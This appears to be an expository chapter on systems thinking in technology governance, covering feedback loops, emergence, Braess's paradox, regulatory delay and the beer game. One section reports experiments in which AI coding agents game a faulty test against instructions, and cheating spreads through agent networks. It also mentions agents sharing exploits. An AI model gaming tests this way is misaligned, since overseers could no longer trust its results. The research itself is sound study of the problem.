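# Systems Thinking in Technology Governance: Emergent Properties, Delayed Side Effects and Levels of Change

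## What systems thinking is and how it reached technology policy

Systems thinking is the practice of studying a thing together with whatever it interacts with. In technology policy, the thing might be a pesticide, a car or a social media feed, and the study also covers the people who use it, the firms that sell it, the markets it changes and the rules that apply to it. This broad scope is necessary because some effects come from the interactions. Inspecting a single car, for example, will not explain a traffic jam. Biologists, engineers and management scholars developed the approach between the 1930s and the 1960s, and others later carried it into safety engineering, environmental policy and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI).

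A system is a set of parts whose interactions produce behaviour that matters to the person studying it. A part can be an object, a person, an organisation or a rule, and two parts interact when a change in one alters the other. In *Thinking in Systems*, a widely used introduction to the field, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (2009) contrasts a football team, which is a system, with sand on a road. Adding or removing sand still leaves sand on a road, but adding and removing players at will changes the team.

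Meadows's own definition also requires that a system be organised to achieve something. She infers the purpose from behaviour, so if a government proclaims its concern for the environment but spends almost nothing on it, environmental protection is not its purpose. This approach helps in reading official statements but is awkward to apply to technologies. Nobody designed cars, suburbs and filling stations to achieve anything as a whole, and Meadows accepts that the purposes of many separate actors can add up to an outcome none of them wants. The looser definition leaves purpose out, and the analyst has to say which behaviour needs explaining.

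### Stocks, flows and loops

Meadows begins with the example of a bathtub, which illustrates most of the remaining vocabulary. The water in the tub is a stock, a quantity that accumulates. The tap and the drain set the flows, the rates at which the stock fills or drains. The level rises when the tap delivers more than the drain removes, falls when it delivers less, and holds steady when the two rates match, even though water is still passing through. Populations, bank balances and public goodwill are also stocks.

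People tend to watch inflows and forget outflows. Meadows points out that burning less oil does as much for the remaining stock of oil as finding a new field, although different people profit from it. A stock also takes time to change, even when its inflow or outflow changes suddenly. A 200-litre tub that drains at 20 litres a minute takes ten minutes to empty.

A bather who wants the water at a certain level compares it with that level and opens the tap further the larger the gap. The stock of water then influences its own inflow, and this closed chain of causes is a feedback loop. It is a balancing loop because it pushes a quantity back towards a goal or limit. A thermostat works in the same way, as does a cup of coffee cooling to room temperature, although the coffee cools through a physical process rather than a decision.

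A balancing loop can fall short of its goal. Suppose the drain leaks 10 litres a minute and the bather adds half a litre a minute for every litre missing. Inflow equals leakage when the water is 20 litres below the target, so a bather who wants 150 litres gets 130. Similarly, in Meadows's simulation of a heated room, the thermostat is set to 18°C but heat escapes through the walls, and the temperature levels off slightly below 18°C. An employer who hires to fill vacancies while staff keep resigning will stay understaffed for the same reason.

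In a reinforcing loop, a change produces more change in the same direction. For example, a larger bank balance earns more interest, which enlarges the balance. Over twelve years, $100 grows to about $127 at 2 per cent a year and to about $314 at 10 per cent. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time. Reinforcing loops can also cause decline, as when eroded soil supports fewer plants, leaving fewer roots to hold the soil, and more of it washes away. Engineers use "positive feedback" for what Meadows calls a reinforcing loop and "negative feedback" for a balancing loop, whether or not the result is welcome.

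### One car, studied twice

A car illustrates why it matters whether we study the parts or the whole. An engineer can measure on a test bench how much fuel the engine burns at each speed, then take it apart and find the worn valve. The results are precise, and anyone with the same engine can check them. They support firm statements such as "this engine uses half the fuel of the old one".

They do not show how much fuel the country will save. A country with 30 million cars that replaces 2 million a year would need fifteen years to put the better engine in every car, even if every new car had it from tomorrow. After three years, a fifth of the cars would have it, and fuel use would be down by a tenth if people drove as far as before. Meadows makes the same point about oil shocks: once an economy has a large stock of oil-burning engines, it cannot switch quickly to another fuel, even when the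 oil price jumps.

The proviso about driving is needed because how much people drive depends on feedback loops that a bench test cannot show. Cheaper driving may lead people to drive more. New roads make distant housing practical, the residents of that housing need cars, and their numbers strengthen the case for more roads. Congestion counteracts this growth because slow journeys deter some drivers.

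The wider analysis does not help with a worn valve or a badly designed brake. Its conclusions are also harder to check than those from repeated engine tests, because nobody can rerun the growth of a suburb without the motorway. A diagram of the loops shows the direction of each influence but not its size, so answering whether congestion outweighs road-building requires data on how people travel. Meadows calls the systems view and analysis by parts complementary, comparing them to a telescope and a microscope.

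The logical case for including the interactions is fairly modest. *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"* (Drack and Pouvreau, 2015) recounts an argument by the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby that the same parts can be coupled in different ways, so predicting how a machine will behave requires knowing both how each part behaves and how the parts are coupled. A list of parts is therefore an incomplete description, though the whole can still be analyzed. An engineer who also models the traffic has already begun to supply the missing information.

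### Complicated and complex

Many writers reserve systems thinking for complex systems, which they distinguish from complicated ones. A complicated system has many parts, but anyone who studies it carefully enough can predict its behavior. In a complex system, the parts respond to one another and adapt, so an intervention changes the thing it was meant to fix. The philosopher Paul Cilliers classed cars, jumbo jets and computers as complicated, and organisms, language and society as complex.

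Glouberman and Zimmerman (2002) applied this distinction to Canadian health care reform in *Complicated and Complex Systems*. According to BetterEvaluation's summary, they argued that reformers had kept treating a complex system as a complicated one, and that many of its problems could be solved by viewing it differently. In safety engineering, Engineering X's *Beyond the boundaries* describes the two kinds of system as fundamentally different.

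*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) acknowledges that complex systems have no standard definition and places them somewhere between a mechanical clock and a roll of the dice. It counts adaptability among their core characteristics. The computer scientist John Holland, cited in *Emergence* (2025), instead distinguished them by emergence, the appearance of properties in the whole that do not come from adding up the parts. These criteria can give different results. The weather, for example, does not learn or adapt, yet most scientists would call it complex.

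*Collapsing the Complicated/Complex Distinction* (van der Merwe, 2023) makes the most direct case against the distinction, arguing that no sharp boundary between the complicated and the complex exists in nature. The boundary can't lie between living and non-living things, because the climate is non-living but complex. Nor can it lie between physical and social things, because even Cilliers's car rusts and wears in unpredictable ways and constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings. On this view, everything is complex to some degree.

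Rust rarely stops an engineer from predicting a car's braking distance, so it gives a policymaker little reason to change anything. More usefully, van der Merwe concedes that the distinction between complicated and complex systems can stay as a working tool. For practical purposes, a system counts as complicated when models that reduce it to simple rules or parts predict it successfully. The label then depends on the question as well as the object, so a car is complicated to a mechanic repairing it but complex to a planner predicting where people will live in thirty years.

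### From wartime engineering to AI governance

The oldest strand of the field comes from biology. In the late 1920s the Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy argued that studying an organism's processes one at a time does not show how they are coordinated. His 1972 paper *The History and Status of General Systems Theory* explains why science had been slow to take this up. Its methods suited one-way causes between two variables, such as the pull of the sun on a planet, but the standard techniques could not handle even three bodies attracting one another. As a remedy, he proposed a general systems theory, a search for laws that hold for systems of any kind. He first presented it in the 1930s and published it after the Second World War. Biological equations for competing species, for instance, also describe other processes of growth and decline. A society for the subject drew up its programme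 in 1954, and one of its main aims was to transfer models between fields.

Cybernetics developed alongside it from a more technical starting point. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, named the field and defined it in a 1948 book as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The field's central idea was negative feedback, in which a system measures its error and acts to reduce it. A hand reaching for a pencil and a steering engine holding a ship on course both work this way, and both can overcorrect and swing back and forth.

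Overcorrection was also central to the work that brought feedback into management. Jay Forrester had built control systems for radar antennae and gun mounts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) before moving to its new management school in 1956. Managers at General Electric asked him why their appliance plants ran three or four shifts in some years and laid off half the staff a few years later. The business cycle did not seem enough to explain the swings. Forrester's 1989 talk, *The beginning of system dynamics*, describes his method. He ruled columns in a notebook for inventories, employees and orders, applied the company's own rules to work out the next week's hiring, and used the result as the starting point for the week after. Employment swung even when he held incoming orders constant.

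That calculation proved that the company's rules were enough to cause such swings, but not that they had caused these ones. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System* reports that Forrester also traced a series of fluctuations at the factory back to the original orders from retail stores, plotting stocks and orders week by week along the distribution chain. The case became the model for system dynamics, which uses equations to simulate stocks, flows and feedback loops. Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, calls Forrester's *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) the field's founding work.

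Meadows, who learned the method in Forrester's circle, concluded from it that a system largely causes its own behaviour. Some of her examples stretch this claim. She writes that the flu virus does not attack people and that they set up the conditions for it to flourish, but she also lists smallpox among the serious problems that people solved by going after an outside cause.

System dynamics reached public policy through cities. In 1968 Forrester began working with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, on a model of urban decline. In the model, low-cost housing deepened poverty because it drew in people who needed jobs while taking up land where firms could have created them. An official from Harlem told Forrester that a model without race in it was not about the urban problem. By Forrester's account the man later changed his mind, but that does not answer his objection to what the model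 left out. A world model followed in 1971, and then *The Limits to Growth*, with Meadows as lead author. She later wrote about leverage points, places in a system where a small change produces a large one, and colleagues published her textbook after her death in 2001.

Two neighbouring fields developed their own approaches to studying whole systems. Systems safety engineering came out of the American missile and aerospace programmes of the 1950s and 1960s, where a machine could be dangerous even if its components were sound. Nancy Leveson at MIT later built on it with a theory that treats accidents as failures of control. Technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's wider effects to inform public decisions, began in the United States Congress in the late 1960s, and Congress set up an office for it in 1972.

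Writers on AI have drawn mainly on complexity science, the study of systems whose many parts adapt to one another. In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues advise policymakers to identify feedback loops, look for second-order effects and expect conflicts between individuals, companies and states. They argue that some harms become visible only at the scale of a society. A single post promoted by an algorithm, for example, does little to the person who reads it. They also fear that governments will not prioritise the full risks of AI until societies depend on it too heavily to change course. LaForge and colleagues call complexity a "useful heuristic" so far and say it remains an open question whether it can yield specific policies. Their proposals partly bear this out, since one can favour shared computing centres for researchers, or channels between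 rival powers for information about AI risks, without any theory of complex systems.

Advocates of systems thinking in technology policy rely on the claims that studying a whole system reveals effects missed by studying its parts separately, and that it reveals them early enough for someone to act. Forrester's work for General Electric is fair evidence for the first claim but not the second, because the plants had already been through the layoffs when the managers came to him.

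## Emergent properties: what the parts do not show

The claim that studying a whole system reveals effects missed by studying its parts rests on the idea of emergence. An emergent property of a whole arises from interactions between its parts, and no part has it alone. A traffic jam is emergent, because one car on an empty road cannot form one. A car's mass is not emergent, because it is the sum of its parts' masses. *Emergence* gives the physical example of gold, which is shiny as a piece but not as a single atom.

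This definition requires only that something new appear at the level of the whole. Writers have associated emergence with many other features, including sudden jumps, order, complexity and unpredictability. According to *Emergence*, nobody has established that any of them is necessary or sufficient for novelty. People arguing about technology often switch between these features, so it helps to compare the main definitions side by side.

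### From Simon to strong emergence

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Simon (1962) gave the most modest version of emergence. He described a complex system as a large number of parts that "interact in a nonsimple way". The whole is more than the sum of its parts in a practical sense, because even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily infer what the whole will do. Simon did not think anything mysterious was involved. A scientist can believe that the parts and their interactions determine everything the whole does and still find it more useful to study the whole.

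In "More is Different" (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that all matter obeys a few fundamental laws, but denied that a scientist could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He argued that large collections of particles need concepts of their own. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) illustrates this with fluids. A molecular description tracks the position and momentum of every particle, whereas fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. Similarly, economists forecast recessions from unemployment and interest rates without following every worker.

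Simon's "real work" is vague. The philosopher Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) replaces it with an exact test for systems whose parts change according to a known rule. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, including the starting state, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives if two or three were. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly and throws off smaller patterns, then settles down after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it. A faster computer would not change the result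 of the test, because the test concerns which derivations exist and the computer would still have to go through the steps.

In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain objects that this condition is too broad, because a patternless jumble might also be impossible to derive without running the program. She therefore also requires that a shorter description can capture the large-scale state.

Strong emergence is the claim that some properties of a whole do not follow, even in principle, from the parts and their interactions. In the version Bedau discusses, the new property also acts directly on the parts, with a power that does not come from them. He calls this logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic", and observes that its defenders kept citing the same papers from some 25 years earlier. Their reliance on old papers suggests that working scientists had found little use for strong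 emergence, though it does not refute the idea.

Strong emergence is of little use to those who govern technology. If a harm did not follow even from complete knowledge of a technology, its users and their interactions, no simulation or hazard analysis could reveal it in advance. None of the examples below depends on this kind of emergence. Weak emergence is more helpful because it identifies cases where someone has to run a simulation or a trial. But it is too narrow as a definition for policy, because it excludes effects that a short calculation can reveal, and some of those matter a great deal to the people affected.

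### A new road that slows everyone down

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described such an effect in 1968. In a common textbook version, 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same destination each morning, through either town A or town B. The road from the start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes when T cars use it. The road from A to the destination is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order.

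Drivers who want the fastest journey will split evenly between the routes, because if one route carried more cars, it would be slower and some of its drivers would switch. With 2,000 cars on each route, the narrow stretch takes 20 minutes and the whole journey takes 65.

The authorities now open a link from A to B with a travel time of practically zero. The first driver to try it takes the narrow road to A, crosses to B and takes the other narrow road to the destination. This journey takes about 40 minutes, a saving of 25, and others follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is still faster than the 45-minute alternative. Every driver therefore uses both narrow roads and the link, and the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who goes back to either old route needs 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody has a reason to change.

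Everyone loses 15 minutes, although each of the original roads is as fast as before for a given number of cars. The loss comes from drivers delaying one another. Each extra car on a narrow road adds a hundredth of a minute to the journey of every car there. With 4,000 cars on the road, an extra driver delays the others by a total of 40 minutes.

The outcome also depends on how many people drive:

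| Drivers | Journey without the link | Journey with the link |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 3,000 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 4,000 | 65 minutes | 80 minutes |

The link therefore helps a small town but harms a larger one. Even with 4,000 drivers, restricting the link to 500 of them would lower the average journey slightly, to 64.7 minutes, though the other 3,500 would each need 67.5 minutes. A planner could not discover any of this by inspecting the link alone.

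The slowdown is not weakly emergent by Bedau's strict test, because it can be derived in a few lines of arithmetic. It does fit the broader definition, since it arises from the interaction of roads and drivers and is not a property of any single road or driver. Technology governance needs the broader definition. How hard an effect is to derive is a separate question, and varies from case to case.

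The example makes the strong assumptions that the number of drivers is fixed, that they all know the travel times, and that each cares only about their own travel time. Traffic data is needed to tell whether a particular new road would have this effect.

### Safety and reliability

Safety engineers often apply a version of the same idea when they describe reliability as a property of a component and safety as a property of a system. A component is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, but whether that is safe depends on what surrounds it. For this reason Leveson, in the slides *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, calls safety an emergent property, and she gives several cases in which reliable parts combined unsafely.

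One example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which was designed to slow its descent with engines and switch them off on landing. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, which the software requirements did not mention. The software was not supposed to be running at that point, but engineers had decided to start it early to spread the load on the processor. It registered the false signals as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

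In Leveson's account, no component failed. One could reasonably argue that the written requirements were also a component, and a defective one, but checking the software against them would have revealed no error. Finding the gap in the requirements takes considering the legs, the sensors and the start-up schedule together.

In a less serious case, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The device worked, but it also disabled cars parked on moving ferries, so customers could not drive off at the other end.

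A system can also be unreliable but safe. A lift that stops at the nearest floor whenever a sensor breaks may be out of service every week without endangering anyone.

The slogan needs qualification. Whole systems also have a reliability, and a power grid with spare lines can be more reliable than any line in it. Component failures also cause accidents. Leveson's slides include a DC-10 crash in which a failed cargo door led to a collapsed floor and a loss of hydraulics. She argues that preventing such failures is not enough, so her hazard analysis method, STPA, looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts.

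Leveson also points out that when engineers analyse parts separately and add up the results, they assume, among other things, that a component behaves the same way when tested alone as it does inside the whole. This assumption is reasonable for a bolt, but a recent set of experiments suggests that it is a poor one for some AI agents, which are programs, built on language models, that plan and use tools with little human direction.

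### Cheating in groups of AI agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments to test whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one visible test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code for particular test inputs, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

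Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then placed agents of the same model in teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a file with the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, and an automatic label marked code that passed the visible tests as accepted. The cheating rate was 94 per cent among agents that saw an accepted cheat and 4 per cent among those that saw only honest work.

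The cheats in these teams came from other live agents, so agents may simply have seen cheats on the problems where cheating was easiest. Other experiments control for this by planting a cheat in the file and varying one detail at a time. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the file also cheated.

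Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Each network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On one problem the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds. On a second problem nobody cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. The comparison between agents with and without cheating neighbours is weaker evidence than the planted files, because Vaid controlled where the cheating started but not which agents it reached later.

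Some of the results suggest that the models already had a disposition to cheat, which the test of lone agents missed, rather than that the cheating was emergent. Vaid told 68 lone agents, in one sentence, that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. They were shown no cheat, yet 30 of them cheated. In many of the planted-file experiments, too, the only live agent was the one reading the file. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A readiness to cheat when cheating appears acceptable thus seems to belong to particular models. A tester could find it in a single agent by supplying the right file, which the agents behind the 7 per cent figure did not have.

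The spread of cheating, however, is a property of the network. A lone agent has no rate of spread, and the share of cheaters after three rounds depended on what the other agents did. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, that share was 12 per cent instead of 30. The two readings are therefore compatible. Each agent is ready to cheat under certain conditions, while the contagion arises in the group, just as each driver in Braess's example wants a quick journey but the network produces the 80-minute travel time.

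Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of other agents. Testing one agent with a realistic shared file would detect a disposition to cheat, but measuring how far cheating spreads requires a group of agents, or at least a simulated group.

Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of agents that shared exploits on a message board. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that saw the exploits may have been the ones most inclined to use them. Vaid's planted files avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

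### "Emergent abilities" of language models

In AI research, "emergent" also has a different meaning. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used it for abilities that large language models have but small ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extending the trend from the small ones. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

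Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps could be an artefact of the scoring. Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.1 per cent. At 70 per cent accuracy per digit it scores 3 per cent, and at 90 per cent it scores 35 per cent. Accuracy per digit has risen in equal steps, but the score has stayed near zero and then jumped. A measure that gave credit for each digit would show a steady rise.

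By 2026 researchers were no longer simply choosing between the two positions. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps in performance. Researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures and in the internal workings of models during a single training run. They do not yet know which jumps in performance reflect a real change inside the model. The whole can also change suddenly when no single part does. In one controlled study that the review describes, many small components developed gradually, but their combined effect appeared abruptly.

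Forecasting has also improved, within limits. According to the same review, researchers can use experiments on small models to predict whether an ability will have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when an ability would appear in individual training runs of small models. In all 15 runs held back for the test, the ability appeared within the predicted range of 300 training steps. Most other evidence for early warning signs comes from looking back at finished runs, and nobody has shown that these methods work for the abilities that most worry regulators.

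Krakauer and colleagues argue that jumps of this kind have little to do with emergence in the technical sense, which requires a new and simpler description of the system but not suddenness. Physics supports this distinction. *Emergence* points out that water's density jumps when it boils, yet liquid and gas are not different in kind, because a suitable path of temperatures and pressures leads smoothly from one to the other. Braess's slowdown, by contrast, is emergent but can build up gradually as drivers discover the link. Evidence about sudden jumps in language models therefore does little to show whether technologies have emergent effects on society.

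### From emergence to unpredictability

Writers on governance often pass quickly from emergence to the claim that nobody can foresee what a technology will do. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, for instance, infer "inherent *unpredictability*" from the emergence and nonlinear behaviour of complex systems. Written out in steps, an argument from emergence alone would run as follows:

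1. A new technology and its users form a system with emergent properties.
2. No part of a system has its emergent properties alone.
3. So nobody can find these properties by studying the parts one at a time.
4. If nobody can find a property by studying the parts one at a time, nobody can predict it before the whole system is running.
5. So nobody can predict the emergent effects of a new technology before its release.

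The opening premise is plausible for most widely used technologies, and the next two steps follow more or less from the definition. The argument goes wrong when it moves from studying parts to predicting wholes, because people may also know how the parts interact. A planner who knows how each road responds to traffic, how many people drive and how they choose their routes can calculate the 80 minutes before anyone builds the link. Bedau says that someone with the rule and all the outside conditions could predict even a weakly emergent state by running the simulation first.

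A defender of the argument can fall back on a weaker premise, that people rarely know the interactions well enough. The history of physics gives this some support. *Emergence* lists superconductivity and superfluidity among the states of matter that theorists failed to predict, although they knew the laws governing the particles. Theorists did predict some states, such as topological insulators, which conduct electricity on their surface but not inside, but they worked from simplified models and never from a full description of a particular material. If the behaviour of electrons is this hard to predict, the behaviour of people is unlikely to be easy, and people also change what they do when they learn of a forecast.

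But this premise is a claim about current knowledge, and it needs evidence in each case. The difficulty also depends on what someone wants to predict. No general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary pattern in the Game of Life will ever settle down, but running enough random starting patterns gives a quite accurate measure of how often they produce a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid. Similarly, a regulator does not need to know the path of every car to know the average journey time.

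Vaid's experiments fall somewhere in between. Few people would have guessed that one sentence about how the system accepts work could raise cheating among lone agents to 44 per cent. But finding this out took 68 runs, and a developer could run the same test before releasing a product if someone thought to vary that sentence.

Even a correct model gives wrong answers when its inputs are wrong. If the planner in Braess's example counted 2,000 drivers when there were really 4,000, the planner would expect the new road to shorten each trip by 15 minutes, but it would actually make each trip 15 minutes longer.

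## Feedback and delay: why side effects arrive late

A side effect can be easy to predict and still take decades to appear, while people go on using the technology that causes it. Delay also makes remedies less effective, because anyone working from old information is correcting the problem as it used to be. Calculations short enough to do by hand can show both difficulties.

### A pollutant that rises after the cuts

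Suppose factories emit 10 units of a pollutant every year, and each year 2 per cent of the amount already in the environment breaks down. That amount is a stock, S, and it changes from one year to the next by the rule

S(t+1) = 0.98 × S(t) + 10

If emissions add 10 units a year to a stock that starts at zero, and 2 per cent of the stock decays each year, the stock is 10 units after one year, 19.8 after two and about 166 after twenty. Its growth slows because decay removes more as the stock gets larger, reaching about 3.3 units a year by year twenty. If emissions never changed, the stock would level off at 500 units, where decay removes the same 10 units a year that emissions add.

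In year twenty the government halves emissions. The stock keeps rising, because 5 units a year still come in and only 3.3 go out. It reaches 194 after another twenty years and slowly approaches 250. Holding it at 166 would take a cut of two-thirds instead of half. If the government bans the pollutant, the stock falls by only 2 per cent a year, so it takes about 34 years to halve.

Slow detection makes this worse. Suppose people fall ill once the stock passes 100, which happens in year twelve. A ban that year would bring the stock back below 100 by year sixteen. If doctors need eight years to trace the illness to the pollutant and the ban comes in year twenty, the stock stays above 100 until year forty-six, and people are exposed to harmful levels for thirty more years.

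The problem arises because the pollutant breaks down slowly. If half of it broke down each year, the stock would never exceed 20 and would almost vanish within a few years of a ban. Noise from a machine does not accumulate, so it ends when the machine stops. It is therefore worth asking early whether a technology leaves behind anything that builds up, and how quickly that disappears.

### Correcting on old figures

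Now suppose a city has 1,000 more ride-hailing cars than it wants, and closes part of the gap each year by withdrawing or issuing permits. Let x be the gap in hundreds of cars, k the share of the reported gap that the city corrects each year, and d the age of its figures in years. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

This is a balancing loop, but whether it brings x back to zero depends on the delay:

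| Age of figures | k | Gap from year 0 to year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.8 | 10, 2, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| One year | 0.8 | 10, 2, −6, −7.6, −2.8, 3.3, 5.5, 2.9, −1.5 |
| Two years | 0.8 | 10, 2, −6, −14, −15.6, −10.8, 0.4, 12.9, 21.5 |
| Two years | 0.3 | 10, 7, 4, 1, −1.1, −2.3, −2.6, −2.3, −1.6 |

With two-year-old figures and k = 0.8, the city withdraws 800 permits in the first year, which cuts the surplus from 1,000 to 200. The next two reports still give figures from before the cut, so the city withdraws 800 permits twice more and ends up 1,400 cars short. It then overcorrects in the other direction, and by year eight the surplus is about 2,150, more than twice the original. With year-old figures, the swings gradually shrink toward zero.

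In general, the gap closes only if k, the strength of the regulator's response, is less than 2 cos(dπ/(2d+1)), where d is the age of the data in years. The limit is 2 for current figures, 1 for year-old figures, 0.62 for two-year-old figures and 0.28 for five-year-old ones. A regulator that reacts strongly to old data can therefore cause the swings it is trying to stop.

The regulator could collect fresher figures or, as in the last row of the table, react more gently. It could also keep its strong reaction but subtract from the measured gap the corrections it has made since the figures were collected. With two-year-old data and k = 0.8, the gap would then shrink from 10 to 2 to 0.4, as it does with current data. This works perfectly only if the regulator knows what each correction achieved and nothing else has changed, but even a rough estimate helps.

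Strong action is also less risky when overshooting the target does no harm. Nobody suffers if a useless pollutant falls below the target level, but a shortage of cars leaves passengers stranded.

### The beer game

When deciding how much to correct, many people forget to subtract the corrections already under way. The best-known evidence comes from a board game about selling beer, which Sterman (1987) analysed in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*.

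Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place orders with the next player up the chain. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week and each case owed to a customer costs $1, and the team with the lowest total cost wins the players' stakes. Only the retailer sees what customers want, and the players may not talk to each other. Customers buy 4 cases a week until week 5, then 8 a week for the rest of the game.

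Sterman collected 48 games and kept the 11 with reliable records. Their 44 players included students and senior executives. On average, factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week, although customers never ordered more than 8. Large backlogs were followed by large surpluses. Costs averaged ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings, which used only information the players had. Players tended to do slightly worse in the discarded games, so dropping them did not exaggerate the result.

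To find the cause, Sterman fitted each player's orders to a rule:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock in hand − β × beer on its way)

Orders cannot fall below zero. α plays the same role as k in the city's calculation, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. Costs are lowest when α = 1 and β = 1, so strong reactions are safe if the player counts all the beer on order. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of the beer on order.

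One factory manager ignored the beer already on order (β = 0) and ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall (α = 0.65) three weeks in a row before any of it arrived. The factory later held 69 cases in stock. Sterman compares this to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because you are still hungry. A second factory manager counted the whole supply line, and that factory's orders varied less than the orders it received.

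After the game, most players blamed the customers. When asked to sketch customer demand, they drew a rise and collapse that never happened, and many said they needed better forecasts. Sterman replies that even a perfect forecast will not stop someone who ignores the supply line from ordering too much. A regulator could draw the same wrong lesson from market swings caused by its own late corrections.

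Players' ignorance of demand does not fully explain the swings. Neither do the ordinary business reasons economists have found for orders to swing more than sales, such as ordering in batches or stocking up when prices are low. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed these reasons and told every player the range and likelihood of customer demand, but the swings remained. Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, still found swings when they made demand constant and told everyone so.

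The later experiment also suggests that part of the over-ordering comes from what Croson and colleagues call coordination risk. Even players who understand the game perfectly may want spare stock because they do not trust the others to order sensibly. This does not replace Sterman's account, since players in the experiment also gave too little weight to beer on its way.

Sterman himself doubts that real managers forget what they have ordered. He suggests instead that in real markets the supply line is spread among competitors who do not know one another's plans. He lists commercial construction and electronic components among the markets prone to such swings. If he is right, the remedy for a regulator would be to collect and publish figures on what firms have already ordered or begun to build.

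The problem remains when AI places the orders. Language models that play the game also fail to count the supply line fully, according to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), although letting them negotiate with one another can reduce the swings. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that their decisions can also vary between runs even when demand and stocks are the same.

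### Bathtubs and department stores

The beer game combines several difficulties, so it cannot show separately whether people understand accumulation. In 2000, Linda Booth Sweeney and Sterman gave graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch the water level. Fewer than half got it right. *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) recounts this result and investigates why.

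In one study, 173 students in a graduate course at MIT saw a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute for half an hour. All the students had taken calculus. Nearly all could say when the most people entered (96 per cent) and when the most people left (95 per cent), but only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. Finding the fullest minute takes no arithmetic. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest where the two lines cross. The most common mistake was to choose the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most.

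Cronin and colleagues then tested several explanations on other groups of students. Using fewer data points, a table instead of a graph, or a story about bathtubs or cars made no significant difference. In one experiment, students could leave as soon as they had answered everything correctly, instead of staying for up to an hour, but only 16 per cent identified the fullest minute at their first attempt.

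In an even easier exercise, 10 people entered a store and 5 left every minute, and students had to say how many were in the store each minute. Of 37 students, 18 got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Some may have misread "each minute" as asking for a rate, but this is unlikely to explain all the errors, because none of the 18 could identify when the most people were in the store in the task that followed.

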